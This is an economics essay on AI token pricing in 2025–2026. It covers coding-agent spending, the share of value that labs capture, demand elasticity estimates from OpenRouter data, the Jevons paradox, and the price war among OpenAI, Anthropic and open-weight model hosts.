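Companies' spending on coding agents has risen quickly. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave the average cost of Claude Code as $6 per developer per day, less than half the current figure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer rose twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. The token cost of an average pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19.

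Those figures overstate the increase in spending because they leave out the cost of Cursor, a rival tool that many developers were still using in July. The level of spending also matters more than its growth. An extra $814 a month per developer came with about 18 additional pull requests, or $45 each if AI was responsible for all of them. In early 2025, a pull request cost about $750 in developers' time, at $100 an hour.

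A better reason to worry is that the people who use the tokens usually don't pay for them. A developer with no token limit has little reason to stop before the next token is worth nothing. Some of the spending is careless. Anthropic's documentation traces unexpectedly high bills mostly to long sessions that nobody cleared, or to an expensive model left as the default. Teams of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. Companies can set spending limits for individual employees, but these also prevent some work that would have been worth its cost.

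Wasted tokens cost a firm little when tokens add 5 percent to the cost of a developer, but a great deal when tokens cost more than the developer. At OpenAI, tokens may already cost more than the researchers who use them. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how quickly the researchers' use of coding agents has grown.

### Who keeps the gain

Even a firm that uses AI well may not earn more from it. Suppose a translation agency charges $1,000 to translate a manual, which takes ten hours at $100 an hour. With AI, the job takes six hours and $20 of tokens, so it costs $620. The first agency to adopt AI can still charge about $1,000 and keep about $380. Once its rivals have the same tools, they undercut one another until the price is close to $620, and the customer saves most of the $380.

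AI now saves $400 of labor on every manual, and the lab receives $20 of that, a capture share of 5 percent. But no one's accounts show the full saving as a gain from AI. The lab records only its $20. The agency's revenue has fallen, and its profit is back where it started. The customer pays less for translation but may not know why.

Asking the agency what AI is worth wouldn't help much, because a single firm's willingness to pay can be far below what the industry and its customers would pay together. The agency charges $620 for a manual and spends $600 of that on labor, so it can't pay more than the $20 it already pays for AI. If the lab charged only that agency $100, the agency would have to stop using AI or lose money on every job. But if the lab charged every agency $100, the price of a manual would rise to about $700, and customers would still pay $300 less than before. A firm that reports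 no profit from AI may therefore be telling the truth, even where AI is worth many times its price.

Competition can also push spending above the value of the work. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case might each spend $500 on AI to prepare longer arguments, leaving the odds of winning unchanged. Each firm would say the tokens were worth buying, because it could hurt its chances by stopping alone, but their clients together would have gained nothing.

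### Can anyone estimate a capture share for firms?

For the software company, the researchers' range for the effect of AI on output implies a capture share of 5 to 12 percent, but only if developers cost $100 an hour and the extra code is as valuable as the old. The share could be over half if finished releases are a better guide, and the company is losing money on its tokens if the extra code is worth very little. These figures cover only the programmers at one company in unusually favorable conditions, and the evidence does not support a range for firms in general.

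The share is probably higher for firms than the 1 or 2 percent estimated for American consumers. Unlike subscribers, companies that buy tokens pay more when they use more. Friar says this is the purpose of usage-based pricing, which lets customers "spend more as they find more value". This pricing suggests a higher share but doesn't measure it. To measure it, researchers would need to randomly assign which teams get AI, track the companies' revenue and costs rather than their pull requests, and check whether the companies' customers ended up paying less.

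## How do buyers respond when prices change?

A company that raises its price earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. Price elasticity shows which effect is stronger. Estimates for AI models range from about −0.5 to −1.9, partly because researchers have measured the response to different kinds of price change. (The minus sign means that sales fall when prices rise. A "larger" elasticity here is one further from zero.)

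### Whose price changes

When a lab releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters, so many companies, called hosts, can run the model and sell access to it. Suppose one host sells 100 million tokens a day and raises its price by 10 percent. Its customers move 25 million tokens a day to other hosts of the same model, 8 million to other models from the same lab and 5 million to models from other labs. They stop buying another 2 million altogether. The host loses 40 percent of its sales, so its price elasticity of demand is −4.

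If every host of the model raises its price together, customers gain nothing by changing hosts, so those 25 million tokens stay.

| Who raises prices by 10 percent | Tokens lost per 100 million | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 40 million | −4 |
| Every host of that model | 15 million | −1.5 |
| The lab, on all its models | 7 million | −0.7 |
| Every lab | 2 million | −0.2 |

The numbers are invented, but real elasticities should shrink in the same order, because a price rise that covers more of the market leaves buyers with fewer cheap alternatives. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, the first two rows are nearly the same, since outside hosts almost always charge the lab's price.

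The survey of ChatGPT subscribers in *Beyond Benchmarks* gives rough estimates for the last two rows. If the price rose 25 percent, 34.8 percent said they would leave ChatGPT, including 14.5 percent who would give up AI altogether. This implies elasticities of about −1.4 for the lab and −0.6 for the market, not counting another 21.7 percent who would move to a cheaper plan. The market figure is based on ten people's answers and may understate the response, because some people who planned to switch might give up AI if every company charged more.

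### Measuring elasticity on OpenRouter

Labs rarely change a model's price after launch, so researchers have few changes to study. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them by editing one line of code.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used the fact that hosts of the same open-weight model charge different prices. (Mert Demirer also worked on the GitHub study, with a different team.) They collected 32,539 daily records, each showing one host's sales of one model, and fitted this equation:

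log(tokens) = β × log(price) + controls + fixed effects

Here β is the elasticity. The controls are the host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest text it accepts. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each date, model or host, which removes any difference that the whole group shares.

| Fixed effects | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Each date | −0.55 |
| Each date and each model | −1.08 |
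| Each model on each date, and each host of each model | −1.11 |

The first estimate compares good models with bad ones. Good models cost more and still attract more use, which hides part of the response to price. The second compares hosts of the same model, but a cheap host may also be better in ways the researchers can't see. The third, which the researchers prefer, controls for any lasting advantage of a host and for anything that changes demand for the whole model on a given day, so it relies on hosts changing their prices or entering and leaving the market.

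The estimate's standard error is 0.22, so the data are consistent with values from about −0.7 to −1.5. It covers only open-weight models, because prices for closed models barely differ between hosts. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically based partly on price. The method measures reactions over days, but a company might take months to redesign a product around cheaper tokens.

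The researchers called these estimates preliminary. The abstract of the version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 no longer mentions an elasticity.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University study, included closed models. The prices of individual models hardly changed between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped each lab's models into flagship, balanced and value products and used the average price buyers paid for each group. The main estimate was −0.78.

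That estimate depends on a guess about how much AI use could have gone through OpenRouter but did not. Lisk assumed this amount equaled the use OpenRouter recorded. The elasticity becomes −1.10 if the amount was half as large and −1.21 if it was one and a half times as large. If it was twice as large, the demand model breaks down and implies that buyers want more when prices rise. A group's average price can also fall when customers choose a cheaper AI model within it, even if no seller changes a price. The study therefore can't establish whether the elasticity is above or below one in magnitude, which matters a great deal for pricing.

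### Why buyers stay with expensive models

Many buyers ignore large price differences. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 and earned over 95 percent of the revenue. Closed models cost roughly six times as much as open ones, which typically matched the best closed models on standard tests within three to six months. Some customers were paying more for a closed model that scored worse than an available open one. If they had all switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent.

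Developers do not always prefer the cheaper closed model. In April 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a well-known coding test, 72.9 percent to 60.4 percent, but developers used Claude more, according to Fradkin (2025) in *Demand for LLMs*. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have strengths the test doesn't measure, or that coding tools worked better with it.

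Buyers may also care about reliability, privacy and support. Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons from habit or ignorance of the alternatives, so their 70 percent figure does not measure wasted money.

Changing models also takes work. Developers build their instructions, tests and connections to other software around one model. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to one.

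Some of the cost of switching providers appears on the bill. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports the cost of moving a 100,000-token conversation from a DeepSeek model to one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The old provider could read the conversation from its cache at a low price, but the new one had to process it from scratch. The new provider charged about 20 times the old one's cache price per token and split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, so reading the history cost about 28 times as much. Other charges narrowed the gap in the total bill. For text that neither provider had processed before, the new one was 44 percent cheaper. A developer can avoid the extra cost by waiting until the next conversation to switch.

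Large savings can outweigh the trouble of switching models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the example of the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. By mid-2026, open-weight models generated 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post. That is a large change from 2025, although open models would account for only a little over a quarter of spending if closed models still cost six times as much per token.

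Buyers seem more willing to switch for a better model than for a lower price. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a frontier model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other labs take about four fifths of the lost share, and almost none is lost to price competition. But closed models changed price in fewer than 5 percent of the months they were on sale, so there was little price competition to observe. A large price cut might still attract customers.

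### OpenAI's summer discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made large cuts to the prices of Terra and Luna, the mid-range and cheapest versions of GPT-5.6, which it had launched on 9 July. Sol, the most capable version, stayed at full price. From 27 July to 14 August, developers who used Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna, which raised the total discounts on OpenRouter to 60 and 90 percent. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, though cheap Chinese models had also put it under pressure.

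OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the offer with use from 8 to 26 July. For price changes this large, the elasticity is best calculated with logarithms, which treat one big cut as a series of small ones. For Terra:

elasticity = ln(5.6) / ln(0.4) = −1.88

| Model | Price compared with launch | Tokens compared with before | Elasticity | Spending compared with before |
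|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.4 times | 5.6 times | −1.88 | 2.2 times |
| Luna | 0.1 times | 13.8 times | −1.14 | 1.4 times |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | | 1.1 times |

The elasticity and spending figures use OpenRouter's data and assume that the full discounts applied throughout. Accounting for the first three days at half price changes Luna's elasticity to about −1.2 and its spending to 1.5 times its earlier level, but barely changes Terra's figures.

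Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the offer began, and the comparison period started the day before they launched. Developers were still testing them, so use would probably have grown at full price too. Sol launched on the same day and its use grew by only 11 percent, which suggests that newness explains little of the growth in Terra and Luna. But Sol is an imperfect comparison, because some of its users may have switched to Terra or Luna, which were cheaper.

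Usage after the offer gives a better reason for doubt. When the half-price deal ended on 15 August, both models' prices on OpenRouter doubled. With an elasticity of −1.1, their use should have fallen by about half, but average use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the offer. The same formula would give a positive elasticity of about 0.5, which would mean that the higher price attracted buyers.

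More plausibly, use was growing for other reasons, so some of the earlier rise had little to do with price. The discounts may also have persuaded developers to build the models into their products, where the models stayed after the price went up. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer, 32 percent kept using them afterward, and 18 percent used them at least as much as before. Since total use rose while most customers left, those who stayed must have been unusually heavy users. Six days is too short to tell whether they would keep paying the higher price.

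These elasticities also don't describe the whole market. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other labs lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from other labs. If those tokens would otherwise have gone to competitors, total AI use rose much less than use of the two discounted models.

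But share figures alone can't show how many tokens moved from other models. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so other labs would have lost share even if every extra token had been new use. Most other labs' token use rose during the offer, though Anthropic's did not. The figures do suggest that OpenAI's other models were the closest substitutes. Those models lost almost 30 percent of their earlier share, while other labs together lost about 6 percent of theirs.

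### When GPT-5.5 cost twice as much

In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4. A million tokens cost $5 for input and $30 for output. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, looked at OpenRouter users who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Their cost per million tokens rose by 49 to 92 percent, depending on prompt length. It rose less than the list price partly because GPT-5.5's answers to long prompts were 19 to 34 percent shorter.

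Some customers will evidently pay at least 50% more for a better model. But Summerville's comparison leaves out everyone who kept GPT-5.4 or moved to another lab, and does not report whether those who switched used fewer tokens. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Pricing keeps me from using GPT-5.5 more often*, a developer who pays out of pocket says they often use the older GPT-5.3 Codex, at $1.75 and $14, even though they expect better results from GPT-5.5.

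Even complete records would not yield an elasticity here, because price and quality rose together. If use had stayed the same, buyers might not care about price, or they might have thought the better model was worth the extra money.

### What the estimates imply for prices

In the earlier example of a seller without rivals, the best price of 60 met a condition that economists call the Lerner rule:

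(price − serving cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

Elasticities are given here without their minus sign. To maximize profit, a seller facing an elasticity of 2 should keep half the price as margin, which means charging twice its serving cost. If the elasticity is 1.1, it should charge eleven times its serving cost. When the elasticity is close to one, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the price the seller should charge.

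| Estimate | Elasticity | Most profitable margin | Price as a multiple of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra during the discount | −1.88 | 53% | 2.1 |
| Luna during the discount | −1.14 | 88% | 8 |
| Hosts of open-weight models | −1.11 | 90% | 10 |
| Lisk's main estimate | −0.78 | none | none |

At an elasticity of −0.78, no price can satisfy the rule, and the seller should charge more. Lisk suggests that labs may be charging less than the most profitable short-run price to attract users who will later find it hard to leave. This is plausible, but the reasoning depends on the −0.78 estimate. Lisk's other assumptions give elasticities of −1.10 and −1.21, and at those values we can't tell whether the labs are charging too little without knowing their serving costs.

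The 90 percent margin for hosts of open-weight models is hard to believe. Anyone with suitable chips can offer the same model, and more than 20 hosts compete to sell some of these models. A host charging ten times its costs would soon lose business to a cheaper one. Buyers' real response to a lasting price difference is therefore probably stronger than the estimate of −1.11. Hosts may also cut prices when business is slow, which would make buyers appear less responsive to price than they are.

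By a similar calculation, even if OpenAI's discounts caused the whole rise in use, Terra's discount raised profit only if the serving cost per token was below 27 percent of the launch price. For Luna, that cost had to be below about 3 percent of the launch price, because OpenAI was serving almost fourteen times as many tokens for 1.4 times the revenue. The calculation leaves out any profit from customers who stayed.

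The rule also assumes that each firm sells one product, as *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) notes. But OpenAI sells several that compete with each other. When Luna gets more expensive, some of its customers move to Terra, so OpenAI loses less than Luna's own elasticity suggests and should charge more for Luna than the rule implies.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimates imply that Anthropic's margin after serving costs is about 40 percent, which would maximize its profit if its elasticity of demand were −2.5. The OpenRouter estimates are all smaller in magnitude, which suggests that Anthropic could have earned more in the short run by charging more. Anthropic's large business customers may respond even less, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch. But none of these studies measures how Anthropic's customers would react to a lasting price rise across all its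 models, and the short-run estimates probably understate that reaction. Competition has also increased. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers offering the best available combinations of price and quality, compared with two developers three years earlier.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but steam power became so much cheaper that people used far more of it. This effect, called the Jevons paradox, would occur in AI if reducing the computing needed per token increased the total amount of computing used.

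If the computing needed per token halves and the price halves with it, whether total computing rises depends on the price elasticity of demand across the whole market.

| Market elasticity | Tokens used | Total computing | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 41% |
| −1 | 2 times | unchanged | 100% |
| −1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 183% |

The rebound is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. Energy researchers call a rebound above 100 percent "backfire" (*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, 2025). Backfire requires an elasticity larger than one, which would also mean that lower prices increased total spending on AI.

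Use of AI grows partly because models improve and more people learn what to do with them, so rising use alone doesn't establish the paradox, though people often cite it as evidence. For example, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains as the company found new uses for AI. That demand might have grown even faster without those gains.

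Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025, so cheaper tokens can't explain that year's growth. The price of a given level of ability did fall, but buyers spent much of the saving on better models. The journal version of the Demirer study, as quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a standard index during 2025. If better models need more computing per token, upgrading could increase total computing even if the number of tokens didn't rise.

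Demirer and colleagues conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run, because they found an elasticity of about one for individual hosts and the market's must be smaller. This conclusion is weaker if the figure for hosts is too low, as the Lerner rule suggests. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also describes overall demand as inelastic (an elasticity below one), but notes that people used some very cheap models for many more tasks.

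Cloud computing is the older market most like AI access. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists a price elasticity of −1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and newer estimates for rented computers that mostly lie between −0.5 and −0.94. Customers may have responded more strongly when the technology was new and they were still discovering uses for it, as is arguably the case with AI now.

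*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, because more computing keeps improving their answers. But unlimited demand alone does not produce the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use of a resource. A company that always spends $1,000 a month on AI has a price elasticity of exactly one. Whenever efficiency gains halve both the computing needed per token and the price, it buys twice as many tokens, however low the price gets, and its total use of computing stays the same.

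To show that the paradox holds for AI, researchers would need a lasting price cut that affected only some buyers, while model quality stayed the same. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could give randomly chosen customers a discount on every model for a year, then compare their total computing use with that of other customers. It would have to include use outside the marketplace, since customers might move existing work onto the marketplace to get the discount.

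## How far have token prices fallen, and why?

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from 7 percent a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mainly because researchers track different prices: the lowest price for a given level of ability, the list prices of models, or the average price buyers pay.

Suppose a lab sells a model that scores 50 on a test for $10 per million tokens. A year later it launches a model that scores 70 for $10, and a small one that scores 50 for $1. The price of a model that scores 50 has fallen by 90 percent, but a customer who always buys the lab's best model still pays $10 per million tokens.

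### The price of a given level of ability

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of an equally capable model fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, which would bring it to about 3 cents.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The lowest price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

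Prices fall by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology remove it. If so, part of the 13-fold fall comes from shrinking margins.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in token prices at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. An older estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

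*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a much slower fall, about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu estimated the ability of 782 models from their test scores, then compared the list prices of equally able models from month to month. This method gives each listing the same weight, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest way to reach a score. Zhu also measures the price per token rather than per question, which misses any savings from models that use fewer tokens.

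The choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest price fell by only 37 percent a year among models better than the median model on sale in January 2025, and by 57 percent among models better than three quarters of those on sale that month. Zhu's thresholds and period differ from Epoch AI's, and the period ends just as the largest price cuts began.

All these estimates depend on test scores. If a developer trains a small model on the test questions, its score will overstate its ability, and the price of ability will seem to fall faster than it does. Zhu found possible signs of this in six of nine important tests. Leaving out those six lowers the main estimate from 40 to 29 percent a year, and another version from 59 to 32 percent.

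The 13-fold figure is therefore best read as the saving for the few buyers who need a fixed test score and always switch to the cheapest model that reaches it.

### List prices and the average price paid

Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell by about 7 percent a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent. The 40 percent fall came entirely from better models at similar prices. About half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

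*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but do not fall steadily for flagships. However, the study defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. If a lab's next top model costs $4, it counts as mid-range, so the measured flagship price can never fall below $5.

The average price paid per token stayed roughly level in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens before discounts for cache reads, according to Demirer and colleagues. It seems to have fallen in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports figures from Vercel, which runs a service that passes developers' requests to many models. By October, the average cost per token on that service was 43 percent of its April level, although total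 spending had risen.

Some of that fall may reflect a change in what people buy. Most of the tokens coding agents use are cheap cache reads, so the average cost per token falls as agents spread, even if no list price changes.

### The price war of 2026

From July onward, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices every few weeks. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, from Woolf's timeline and Willison's record. The last column shows the cost of a coding session with 20 million tokens read from cache, 0.3 million new input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens and that no surcharges apply.

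| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cache read | Output | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $28.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $14.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $0.10 | $6 | $2.90 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $14.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna (new price) | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.58 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (three-month offer) | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $11.20 |
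| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $13.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $28.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $7.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $5.60 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.28 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $3.60 |
| 10 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $10.40 |
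| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $14.40 |

Anthropic also cut the price of its small model by 90 percent, from $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5 to $0.10 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5. In late October, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5, less than half the launch price of GPT-5.6 Terra.

Other prices went up. OpenAI had doubled the price of its main model in April, when it released GPT-5.5. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output, but scheduled both prices to double on 1 December. That would raise the cost of the coding session from $3.60 to $7.20, the same as with Opus 5.5.

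Sellers can also charge more for the same text without raising the price per token, by dividing it into more tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6, but it divides text into more tokens. Willison counted 42 percent more tokens for an English document, 27 percent more for a file of Python code and almost no difference for Chinese. For the English document, the input cost therefore falls by only about 5 percent.

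Long prompts can cost more too. Haiku 5.5 charges five times its normal price for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

### How much do cheaper cache reads save?

A coding agent resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so most of the tokens it uses are cache reads. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cache reads by 75 percent and left the input and output prices unchanged.

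| | Tokens | Cost with Fable 5 | Cost with Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 20 million | $20 | $5 |
| New input | 0.3 million | $3 | $3 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $5 | $5 |
| Total | 20.4 million | $28 | $13 |

The session becomes 54 percent cheaper. Woolf claims a saving of 70 to 75 percent because cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of "token expenditure" in agentic coding. In this session, they are 98 percent of the tokens but only 71 percent of the cost, because each one is cheap. The saving is 75 percent of that 71 percent, or 54 percent. To save 70 percent, cache reads would need to be 93 percent of the cost, which would require 112 million of them with the same input and output.

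A real day's work gives nearly the same result. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison used 57.6 million tokens of cache reads, 0.77 million of cache writes (new text stored for later rereading), 0.06 million of other input and 0.3 million of output, for about $83. These counts produce that total if cache writes cost 1.25 times the input price. Cache reads made up 69 percent of the bill, so Fable 5.1's prices would have reduced it by 52 percent, to about $40.

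Woolf's other totals match the coding session better. Woolf puts the saving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol at 75 percent, and the session gives the same figure. For the move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Woolf estimates 40 to 60 percent, and the session gives 49 percent.

### Why identical products sell for little more than they cost to serve

Suppose two hosts offer the same open-weight model. Each pays 20 cents to serve a million tokens, charges $1 and sells a billion tokens a day, for a daily profit of $800. If one of them cuts its price to 90 cents, all the customers move to it, because the product is the same. It now sells two billion tokens and earns $1,400, while its rival earns nothing. The rival can win everyone back at 80 cents and earn $1,200. Each host gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price is close to 20 cents and a further cut would mean selling at a loss.

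Both hosts would have been better off if the price had stayed at $1, but neither can keep it there alone, and any company with suitable chips can compete with them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 a year later. By then, at least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open models. At equal benchmark scores, open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones.

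Prices don't fall all the way in practice. Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between hosts of the same model, partly because faster hosts charge more. A host whose chips are already busy also gains nothing by cutting prices to attract more customers.

The license can also limit competition. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can use K3 commercially. OpenRouter listed seven hosts for K3 at first, and most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 and $15.

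A closed model has no identical competitor, but its price still depends on what else customers can buy. If an open model costs 20 cents per million tokens and a customer thinks Claude is worth $3 more, Anthropic can charge that customer up to $3.20. If a better open model comes out at the same price and reduces Claude's advantage to $1, the limit falls to $1.20.

### Why closed models held their prices in 2025

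Most closed models kept their launch prices in 2025, although by this reasoning they should have become cheaper as open models improved. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, the chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9 percent for closed models and 10.5 percent for open ones. If each week is independent, the chance over twelve weeks is roughly 10 percent for a closed model and 74 percent for an open one.

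One reason is that the labs competed by offering better models for the same money. For example, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A lab that cuts the price of an existing model also gives the discount to customers who would have stayed anyway. Many would have, since about half of the firms on Microsoft's cloud used only one model. A lab can instead launch a separate cheap model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 mini and nano, to attract customers who care about price while the others keep paying for the larger one. The cloud companies that resold closed models didn't undercut the labs, because their contracts typically required them to charge the same price.

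### What changed in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their price cuts to lower serving costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own software, which reduced the cost of serving it by 20 percent. The model's experiments also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they reduce the cost per token by about 30 percent.

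A 30 percent saving in serving costs is far smaller than the 80 percent cut in Luna's price. Suppose Luna cost 20 cents to serve for each dollar OpenAI charged at launch. The saving would lower that cost to 14 cents, so the new price of 20 cents would leave OpenAI a 30 percent margin, down from 80 percent. If Luna had cost 40 cents to serve, OpenAI would now be spending 28 cents for every 20 cents of revenue.

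OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, but it presumably knew about most of those when it announced Luna's first price, five weeks before the cut. The savings it describes came from work on Sol, whose price it didn't change when it cut Luna's. Unless Luna became more efficient in ways OpenAI hasn't described, most of the cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

Over longer periods, technology explains more of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* looks only at open models, where competition keeps margins thin, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It finds that better models and software raise efficiency about 3-fold a year. Two successive 3-fold falls make a 9-fold fall, so this gain accounts for about half of a 10-fold annual fall in price and a larger share of a 5-fold one.

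Hardware has also become better suited to agents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the cost of a unit of computing stayed the same that year, the cost of running an agent fell by about 43 percent.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes almost all of the price decline to better technology. But its productivity index treats a model's price as its production cost, so a seller that only cuts its margin seems to have become more efficient.

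Competition fits the size and timing of the 2026 cuts better. In April, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V4 Flash, an open-weight model priced at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Luna launched at $1 and $6. Woolf argues that without the cut, Luna would have compared poorly with another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (Stenlund, 2026) also links the summer's cuts to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were winning business customers in the United States and Europe.

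The American labs also responded to each other. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. In November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 80 percent of its predecessor's price, and a week later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input and output prices.

Customers had more reason to compare prices than in 2025, because coding agents had made their bills much larger. Uber used up its AI budget for 2026 in four months, then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. *better call sol the workhorse* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging businesses' concerns about cost when GPT-5.6 came out. Switching had also become easier. Woolf notes that in some coding tools, a developer can try another company's model by changing one setting.

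Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) also connects the price war to plans to go public, noting that both OpenAI and Anthropic needed to show investors a sustainable business before listing. This could push prices in either direction. A company about to list may cut prices to show fast growth or to stop a rival from gaining customers, but it also has to publish its margins, and low prices make those look worse. The planned listings may have made both labs more anxious about market share, but competition from open-weight models, not the listings, explains why the cheapest models had the deepest cuts.

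### Is this a race to the bottom?

In a race to the bottom on price, sellers keep undercutting one another until they earn almost nothing on each sale. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) applied the phrase to the AI industry in August, and *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) raised the possibility of such a race in September.

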